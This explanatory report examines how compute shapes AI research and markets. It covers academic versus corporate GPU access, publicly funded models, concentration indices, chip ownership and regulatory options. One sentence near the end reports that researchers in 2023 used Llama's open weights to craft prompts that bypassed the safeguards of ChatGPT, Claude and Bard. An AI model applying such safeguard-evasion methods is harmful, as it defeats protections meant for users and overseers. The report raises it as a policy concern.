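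| Group | Difference from the estimate, in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | −5 |

The elite universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly because companies seeking an academic partner mostly chose them. The negative numbers mean that lower-ranked universities published less than the estimate, though they may still have published more than before. In the life sciences and economics, by contrast, earlier research had found that non-elite universities were catching up.

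Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split in part to unequal access to computing power. Their evidence is the words in the papers, which show that large companies published more on deep learning than either group of universities. This evidence about why some institutions gained from deep learning is much weaker than the study's evidence about which ones gained. Deep learning made chips, large private datasets and the few people who understood the method all more valuable in 2012, and rich institutions had more of all three.

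Research money has become more concentrated among American universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports on a yearly survey of computing departments that award PhDs. In the latest year, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 25th. The National Science Foundation, the main public funder of this research, made about 20% fewer new grants in 2025 than in the year before, though its total budget was about the same.

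Besiroglu and colleagues looked at models rather than papers. They started with 650 notable models and left out those that counted as notable only because many people used them, since companies can reach users more easily than universities can. They then took the quarter of models that had used the most compute for their time. University teams built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built 81%. Only one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year came from universities alone.

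To find out which topics this affected, Besiroglu and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers for words connected with heavy computing. In the 25 largest areas of machine learning, a 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by university-only teams. The fall was 2.18% in machine translation and largest in language modelling, at 2.76%. The word list is imprecise because it includes terms such as "size", "memory" and "days" that can appear in any paper, but they report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list.

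Academics' share of the papers on a topic can fall just because companies publish more. But some academics clearly did change what they worked on, even though they stayed with language models. After Google released BERT, a language model it had trained, in 2018, researchers began to study how it worked. The number of such papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when they made up about 3% of the conference.

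### What academic researchers have to work with

A typical academic can use about four GPUs at a time, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most respondents could use one to eight GPUs for days, and the better-equipped ones for weeks. Only 10% had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower.

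The survey's 50 respondents heard about it by word of mouth or on social media, and about 60% were PhD students, so they are not a representative sample. But later work with other methods found similar results. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs in the papers they examined, and they also surveyed 229 first authors. For 140 papers, they could compare the number of chips reported with the number the author remembered using. In 46% of cases the author had used more than the paper reported, often because the paper left out some of the team's experiments. The published figures are therefore probably too low, though not by enough to bring academics close to the leading companies.

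The median also hides large differences. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked researchers in universities and companies how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen people, 6.6% of the respondents, had 86% of the GPUs, and 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment they wanted to. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that four institutions hold about 74% of the GPU capacity that Australian research institutions own. In Canada, demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013 to the early 2020s, and the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

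Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what a researcher with a few chips can train. They used several models whose developers had published the full training recipe, including Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s, the GPUs most common in universities, the standard software would have taken 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues then combined methods of saving time and memory in many different ways. Some methods make the software fit the chip better, and others split the model's data across the chips or recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. The best combination reduced the time to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, without changing the training recipe.

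That is slow but possible, whereas the next sizes up are much harder. The version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days to train on four A100s, or 32 days on eight H100s. The result would still be a research model, since the Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Developers now train competitive models of this size on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many, which would take the eight H100s more than four years. At the speed assumed in the cost estimates above, the same eight H100s would need about 30 years to repeat Kimi K2's pre-training and nearly 5,000 years to repeat Grok 4's.

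Academic computing is improving, but more slowly than that of the leading AI developers. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the hardware from papers at three leading conferences on language processing, where both academics and companies publish. The combined peak speed of the GPUs in the median paper rose 14-fold in five years, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100s. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year, or about 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a speed and the other a total, but teams would have to run their chips more than 200 times longer to make up the difference.

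### Models and computers paid for with public money

Researchers can train much larger models when a government gives them a large computer. A respondent in Switzerland told Khandelwal and colleagues about a plan to provide 10,000 H100 GPUs for all the country's universities. In September 2025 the project behind that plan released Apertus, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

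The best-known earlier attempt was BLOOM, which an international group of researchers called BigScience released in July 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues mention it as an example of open science with public support, some of it from GENCI, the French organisation that provides supercomputers for research. OLMo is a similar project, although its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a private non-profit in Seattle. The table compares the training compute of these models, calculated by the usual formula, with that of a leading company's model from the same period.

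| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Company model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | PaLM, 6.5 times as much |
| Apertus, September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Grok 4, about 80 times as much |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, December 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Grok 4, over 400 times as much |

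BLOOM, which was built with public support, had slightly more parameters than GPT-3 and was one of the largest open models of its day. But its final training run cost only about $1.2 million, and like Gopher it was trained on too little text for its size. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for BLOOM and Gopher, slightly higher than for Chinchilla, which was less than half as large as either and came out four months before BLOOM. BLOOM's text also covered 46 languages, so it included much less English than Gopher's. When BLOOM came out, PaLM held the record on the MMLU exam questions.

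Training Apertus took about twice as much compute as pre-training Kimi K2, and the chip time would cost about $9 million at the prices used above. So by 2025 a small country could match the compute a strong Chinese company used for a final training run. Apertus's developers reported that it rivalled similar open-weight models on multilingual tests. That was a good result for a public project, but the best open-weight models of the time were well behind GPT-5 and the other leading closed models.

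The strongest claim for a non-commercial model is Stanford HAI's report that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The chip time to pre-train the OLMo model would cost only about $1.6 million. Stanford HAI attributes the result to careful selection and cleaning of data "alone", but OLMo Think is a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning and test-time compute must have contributed as well. It also came out five months after Grok 4, and small models usually take not much longer than that to match earlier leaders on some tests. The result shows that an outsider with good methods can get close to a recent leader on some benchmarks, which is still far short of leading overall.

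The United States has put more of its public money into sharing computers than into building a national model. The main scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers and data. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 teams in all 50 states in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. The award pays for running the scheme and not for all the computers in it, so the comparison is a little unfair, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

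Shared computers also tend to go to universities that already have ample resources. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the computing time. They may have more projects that need it. Allen and Taufer suggest another reason, that professors with heavy teaching loads lack the time and administrative help to apply.

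Public budgets for AI were already far smaller than private ones before the recent growth. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. In drug research, by contrast, companies have paid for roughly half of the work in recent decades, and governments and charities have paid for the rest.

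### Does it matter if universities cannot build the largest models?

The main worry about the companies' dominance is that their models will get too little scrutiny. A company has reasons to keep a model's weaknesses quiet, and outsiders may lack the means to find them. Besiroglu and colleagues tested one part of this by checking whether researchers published the code behind new models. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a model, academic-only teams released their code about 81% of the time. The study's statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for company-only teams.

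The size of that difference is very uncertain because there are so few papers. The odds that a company team released its code could be anywhere from 5% to 90% of the odds for an academic team. But more recent figures on the models themselves are consistent with the difference. In 2025, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four, according to Stanford HAI.

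Researchers who move to industry also share less of what they find, which makes their later work harder for others to check or build on. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that after a permanent move, they publish 65% fewer papers a year and take out more than six times as many patents. It also reports that their pay rises by 63% more than that of academics who change universities. Some may have moved because they had already lost interest in publishing, so the move may not explain the whole change in their output.

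Independence also matters to individual researchers. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues published a critique of large language models, and a co-author who worked at Google reportedly lost her job over it. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that a tenured professor is better placed to write such a paper. This is only one case, but it shows a kind of pressure that counts of papers or released code don't measure.

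The other fear is that nobody will build models that serve the public but make no money, for instance for rare languages or neglected tropical diseases. The argument for this rests mainly on an analogy with drug companies, which have done little research on the diseases of poor countries. Public projects do seem to choose differently from companies, since BLOOM and Apertus both gave unusual weight to smaller languages. A more direct test would be to measure how badly the companies' own models serve speakers of those languages.

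Some researchers, however, argue that important work does not need the largest models. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared the hardware used in conference papers with the papers' later influence. For each paper that gave both the type and number of its GPUs, they estimated computing capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs by the peak speed of one. The fifth of papers with the most computing capacity accounted for 84 to 90% of the total in each year from 2020 to 2023. The same papers received only 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards.

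The fifth of the papers that used powerful hardware received more than a fifth of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others. After allowing for topic, year and other differences, Chen and colleagues found that ten times the hardware went with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, such as from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Hardware explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citations when added to their statistical model.

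Hao and colleagues also found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more cited work, but they acknowledge that an institution's reputation and other resources probably explain part of the link. Both studies cover only papers that were written, so they miss the experiments that researchers couldn't afford to run. More than half the respondents in the 2023 survey had given up experiments for that reason. Citations also measure influence on other researchers rather than benchmark performance, so an academic can write a highly cited paper about a model that someone else built.

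By Stanford HAI's count, companies wrote 17 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2021, 19 of those of 2022 and only six of those of 2024. This drop is often cited to support the optimistic view, but it deserves less weight because it has two possible explanations. Universities may now do more of the important research, but given the growing secrecy about models, it is at least as likely that companies have stopped publishing theirs.

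The history of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text, provides a better case for academic research. Many researchers credited CLIP's success to its training objective, which was to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Khandelwal and colleagues describe how more careful experiments, years later, showed that the objective deserved less credit. In this kind of research, people change one thing at a time to learn why a method succeeds, and a company in a hurry to release its next model has little reason to do that. The experiments need more chips than most academics have, but far fewer than the record-breaking model did.

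In many fields, universities do basic research and companies turn it into products. This division is much less clear in AI, because the same large models serve as products and as objects of basic research. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and Google was using it in products soon afterwards. If some abilities appear only in very large models, an academic who can't use such a model can't study those abilities, however basic the question.

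Using a model takes far fewer resources than building one, though both sides of the dispute sometimes conflate the two. When Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed in 2018 that commercial face-recognition systems were less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, they needed to be able to test the products but didn't have to train a rival system. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give outside researchers controlled access to their models and that independent auditors check the companies' claims. They also recommend more public computing. The weakness of controlled access is that the company decides who gets it and on what terms.

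Open-weight models avoid that problem, but the largest need more hardware than most laboratories have. Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100s just to run, while most academics in the 2024 survey had between one and eight GPUs, usually older than the H100 and with the same amount of memory or less. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 24 H100s costs about $8,000 a week. A research grant could easily cover that for a short project, but 85% of the academics surveyed had no money set aside for renting computers.

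## How few organisations lead, and whether that will last

Few of the companies that build large models have ever had the best one. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, only four companies, all American, have held first place on broad rankings: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that other companies then overtook it on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024, Google took it in August, and OpenAI soon regained it with an update. On Artificial Analysis's index, xAI's Grok 4 came first in July 2025, and Anthropic's models led from June 2026 until OpenAI drew level in September.

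The leads have often been small. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points on the leaderboard, and Anthropic's, in fourth place, had 1,286. The chance that a user prefers the higher-ranked model's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−difference in points / 400))

so OpenAI's lead of 54 points meant winning about 58% of comparisons. By then 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. Many more companies get close to the front than reach it, and the industry looks more or less concentrated depending on which group one counts.

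### How concentrated is the industry?

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares:

index = 10,000 × (share₁² + share₂² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates or collects the index for each stage of the industry, and three of the figures below come from there.

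| What is counted | Index | Equal firms (or countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Business ties of companies that work on models, 2026 | about 360 | 28 |
| Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Revenue from generative AI, mid-2026 | about 1,900 | 5 |
| Frontier models released, by country, 2026 | 5,539 | 2 |

The lowest figure, from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), counts relationships between companies and ignores their monetary value. The next-lowest counts models, using a definition of "frontier" broad enough to include 164 of them in 2025. It shows that many companies build large models, but it gives a model nobody uses the same weight as the market leader.

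OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In July 2026, no provider had as much as a fifth of its traffic, and Chinese developers together had about two thirds. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenRouter's figures probably make the market look less concentrated than it is, because people who use a routing service are probably more willing than most to shop around for cheap models, and large customers can buy directly from the developer.

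The revenue figure is a rough calculation from numbers that You and Bye report. Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion are about 37% and 23% of the $175 billion that the newsletter Exponential View estimated for the whole industry in June. The squares of those two shares alone give an index of 1,900. If the industry had reached $200 billion, the two companies would add only about 1,500 to the index. Every other company that only develops models earned less than $1 billion a year at the last count. Among 34 AI start-ups, which exclude Google and Meta, the two leaders took 89% of revenue, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

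Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated part of the AI industry. They are indeed less concentrated than chipmaking, where some stages score above 8,000 for concentration. But the conclusion that the market for models is only modestly concentrated is based on OpenRouter's traffic, and the market looks more concentrated when measured by revenue.

### Developers above the compute thresholds

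By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half its estimate for GPT-4. Twelve developers had built them, led by OpenAI with eight, Google with six and Anthropic with five. The other 14 came from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the Opus 4 estimate speculative. It gives no figure for eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Mertens and colleagues used an estimate more than 60 times higher. The true number of developers above 10²⁶ FLOP could easily have been four.

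The list is also a poor guide to who can compete. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were among the best open-weight models when they came out, but each was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to make the list. Several closed models are on it only because their training compute was inferred from their benchmark scores.

A fixed compute threshold also gets easier to pass every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of these models will be far from the frontier, because the largest training runs will also have grown.

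A better measure is the number of notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is three. Epoch AI's main projection is a rise to 11 by 2030, but the past trend is weak, and its other two scenarios give three and 56. In the scenario with three, only one or two developers keep spending as much as the leaders.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

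Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. The rest runs other companies' language models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on social networks.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity that the company disclosed. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales at the time to convert this into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's share was 11%. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and its share was 14%.

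In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave figures for all five developers:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
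| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so "under half" is likely but not certain. The figures for Google and Meta are the least reliable because both also use their chips for advertising and other business. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers, though Epoch AI believes that none of them had as much computing power as these five.

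The order in this table does not match the order of the best models. Anthropic had about two thirds as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and led Artificial Analysis's index the following summer. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic but had no leading model. The comparison is imperfect because the companies added chips in 2026 and use a good part of their computing power to answer users rather than to train models. Still, it suggests that a very large amount of computing power gets a company into the leading group but does not determine its rank within it.

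Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the computing power they use, some of it from rivals. Anthropic rents from Google and has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centres that xAI built to train its own models.

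The two leaders' share is likely to grow. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple what they use each year, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, but the growth rates are close to those of 2025.

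### Why economists expect few leaders

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several can. Training a model costs a great deal up front, but each further answer costs little. A company with more customers can therefore spread the cost of training more thinly, while two companies that train similar models duplicate that expense.

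Vipra and Korinek add that a single model can serve many industries with small changes, which favours a few general suppliers over many specialised ones. Chips, private data and people who have trained large models are also scarce, and the established companies have them. Vipra and Korinek expected a handful of firms to lead and the rest to compete intensely, which fairly describes the market in 2026.

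However, the cost of serving customers has turned out to be far from small. In 2025 Anthropic earned about $4.5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so each dollar of revenue came with 60 cents of inference. If the training bill stayed the same while sales changed,

compute cost per dollar of revenue = 4.1 / revenue in billions + 0.60

At a tenth of Anthropic's sales, the cost would be $9.71 per dollar earned. At Anthropic's actual sales it was $1.51, and at ten times those sales it would be $0.69. Doubling sales again from there would save only five cents more per dollar earned. A small company can't survive with costs this high. Large companies gain little by growing further, and an industry with revenue of $175 billion can support several of them.

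The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes a constant training bill. Leaders raise their training budgets as their revenue grows, and Anthropic may already be spending at a rate of more than $20 billion a year. A developer with $1 billion in sales can't pay for that out of revenue, however efficiently it serves its customers. The cost of building any given model falls quickly, so the main obstacle for a newcomer is the rising cost of keeping up with companies that fund their next model from revenue.

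Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which help to make better models. This cycle can help the richest company stay in front, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, largely because of its coding tools, after spending about 42% as much as OpenAI on rented computing in 2025. Vipra and Korinek had noted that such a lead might be fragile, partly because a language model gains only a little from having more users, whereas a social network becomes more useful as more people join it.

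Competition may reduce the number of leaders. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. They also reported that many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. When close rivals push prices that low, none recovers the cost of training, and those without patient investors eventually have to stop.

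Vipra and Korinek also say that models that improve themselves could make an early lead last. Developers now use their own models for research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. If using models this way speeds up progress, the company with the best unreleased model benefits first. So far, though, the best open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders.

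### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have worried more about the links between companies than about the number of model developers. Akimitsu points out that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviewed the market in 2023, treated computing power mainly as a barrier to entry. In the United States, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, examined the deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply computing power, had made with OpenAI and Anthropic.

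The deals required the developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud service. The staff warned that such arrangements could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and could make switching suppliers costly for the partners. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The British authority decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not moved from influencing the company to controlling it.

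These findings support the claim that scarce inputs hold newcomers back. They give much less support to the prediction that one organisation will win, and no authority has declared the market for models a monopoly.

### New entrants

If entry were impossible, no newcomer would have come close to the front since 2023. Several have, though in very different positions:

| Company | Best position | Who paid for its computing |
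|---|---|---|
| xAI | first in July 2025 | Elon Musk and outside investors, later SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | close follower from December 2024 | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund |
| Moonshot | third in July 2026 | investors, including Alibaba |
| Mistral | among the best open-weight developers in late 2024 | investors, including ASML |
| Amazon | follower in December 2026 | its own cloud and retail business |

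xAI is the only one of the five to have led a broad index, and it spent on the scale of the established leaders. Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months its second model was in the top three. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that the front was open to anyone willing to spend enough. What happened afterwards suggests that staying there is harder. xAI lost first place, became part of SpaceX, and now helps to pay for its data centres by renting them to Anthropic and Google.

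DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to leading with far less compute per training run, but neither has led. Both benefited from methods and models that others had already paid to develop. Mistral has not led either, although it trained two models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Amazon's case shows that money is not enough either. The company owns one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world. Its Ergo model, released in December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Ergo cost a tenth as much to run, so Amazon was competing on price rather than for the lead. Amazon also profits from Anthropic's success because it has invested in the company and rents computing capacity to it.

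Others have dropped out. Inflection, whose investors included Microsoft and Nvidia, trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff.

The record therefore fits a weaker version of the natural-monopoly argument. A newcomer can follow the leaders closely on a modest budget. With enormous spending, a newcomer can also lead for a time, but no company has yet gone from following cheaply to leading.

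### Chips, borrowing and slower growth

Chips are the easiest input for a government to withhold, because so few companies make them. By Akimitsu's figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins a chip's processor to its memory. Three companies make all the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Even companies with money can't always get enough chips. In April 2026 the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that this would still not meet demand.

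A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses this dependence against Chinese developers, who had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

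If Moonshot released a major model every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so Moonshot would be about 3.5 points further behind on average, and about seven points further behind just before each release. This would not reduce the number of leaders, since no Chinese company has led so far. Slower releases might also matter less over time if Chinese chips improve. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, one of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, on chips of its own design.

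Reliance on borrowed money is another weak point. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI companies' borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). "Circular" describes deals like those in the American study, in which a supplier invests in a developer that then spends the money with the supplier. If the developer runs into trouble, the supplier can lose both its investment and a customer.

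Investors had already become more cautious. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). If funding becomes scarce, companies without large revenues would suffer first, which would leave fewer challengers. OpenAI would be vulnerable too, because its planned spending on compute in 2026 exceeds its sales. But a slump could help newcomers by making chips cheaper to rent. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply, and they would probably fall again if the leaders cut their orders.

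Growth in compute will have to slow eventually, even without a crisis. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leaders can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of the available computing power, continued fourfold growth would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion.

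Slower growth could raise or lower the number of leaders. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, followers catch up as the leader gains less and less from extra spending. But followers also need chips, and by then two companies might be renting most of them. The number of leaders may therefore depend more on who holds the chips when growth slows than on the slowdown itself.

### Would more leaders be better?

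Economists usually object to concentrated markets because the few sellers charge more, supply less and have less reason to improve their products. Vipra and Korinek add dangers specific to AI. If hospitals, banks and factories all build on the same model, a single flaw or attack could affect all of them at once. A developer could ruin a business that depends on its model by cutting off access. A company with that much at stake also has the money and motive to influence the rules meant to restrain it. In their later paper, Vipra and Korinek argue that if AI could do any mental work, control of the leading systems would also bring great political power.

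Developers can also harm their customers in less visible ways. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI and also competes with its customers' applications. Such a company can put those customers at a disadvantage without raising their prices. It could, for example, give some firms better access than others. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a few partners build on it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early investor in at least one of them, the payments company Stripe. When Anthropic gave only a few partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had a similar effect on everyone else, whatever its reasons.

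The best reply is that prices fell steeply while only a few companies led. Customers can also protect themselves to some extent by using software that sends each request to the model that suits it best. This makes switching easier, as *The Inference Bottleneck* acknowledges, though a product built closely around one model is still hard to move. These replies are weaker against the danger of shared flaws, which depends on how many customers rely on one model, not on what they pay. They barely answer the argument about political power.

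The case for having few leaders is mostly about safety. A regulator can watch three companies more closely than thirty. Companies in a close race may also cut back on safety work to release their models sooner, while a responsible company with a comfortable lead could wait. Vipra and Korinek describe this argument but give reasons to doubt it. A company can use monopoly profits to build more powerful models faster. Its influence over regulators may cancel out the advantage of being easy to watch. And a promise to put safety first is less credible from a company that has to satisfy investors.

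A slower pace depends on one company being well ahead or on the leaders agreeing to hold back. A regulator now has only three or four leading companies to watch, but they are a few points apart and still racing. Agreements between them to slow down could conflict with competition law, so Vipra and Korinek suggest that the authorities say in advance which kinds of safety agreement they will allow.

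Overseeing the leading companies also does nothing to control models that anyone can download. In 2023 researchers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to design prompts that got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so a regulator that oversees three companies has little time before similar models are available to everyone.

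Regulators could oversee AI development even if many companies built leading models, because the supply of chips is far more concentrated than the market for models and will probably stay that way for longer. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A government could require chipmakers and cloud companies to report their largest customers. The limits of this approach are legal and political, since the most important suppliers are in Taiwan and the Netherlands and answer to other governments.

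Vipra and Korinek propose keeping entry open while regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with standards for safety, quality and fair access. These two aims can conflict. Large companies can bear rules with high fixed costs more easily than small ones can, and rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute will cover more companies as chips get cheaper. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about $14 million of computing at the chip speed and rental price assumed in the cost estimates above, so it already reaches well beyond the leading companies.
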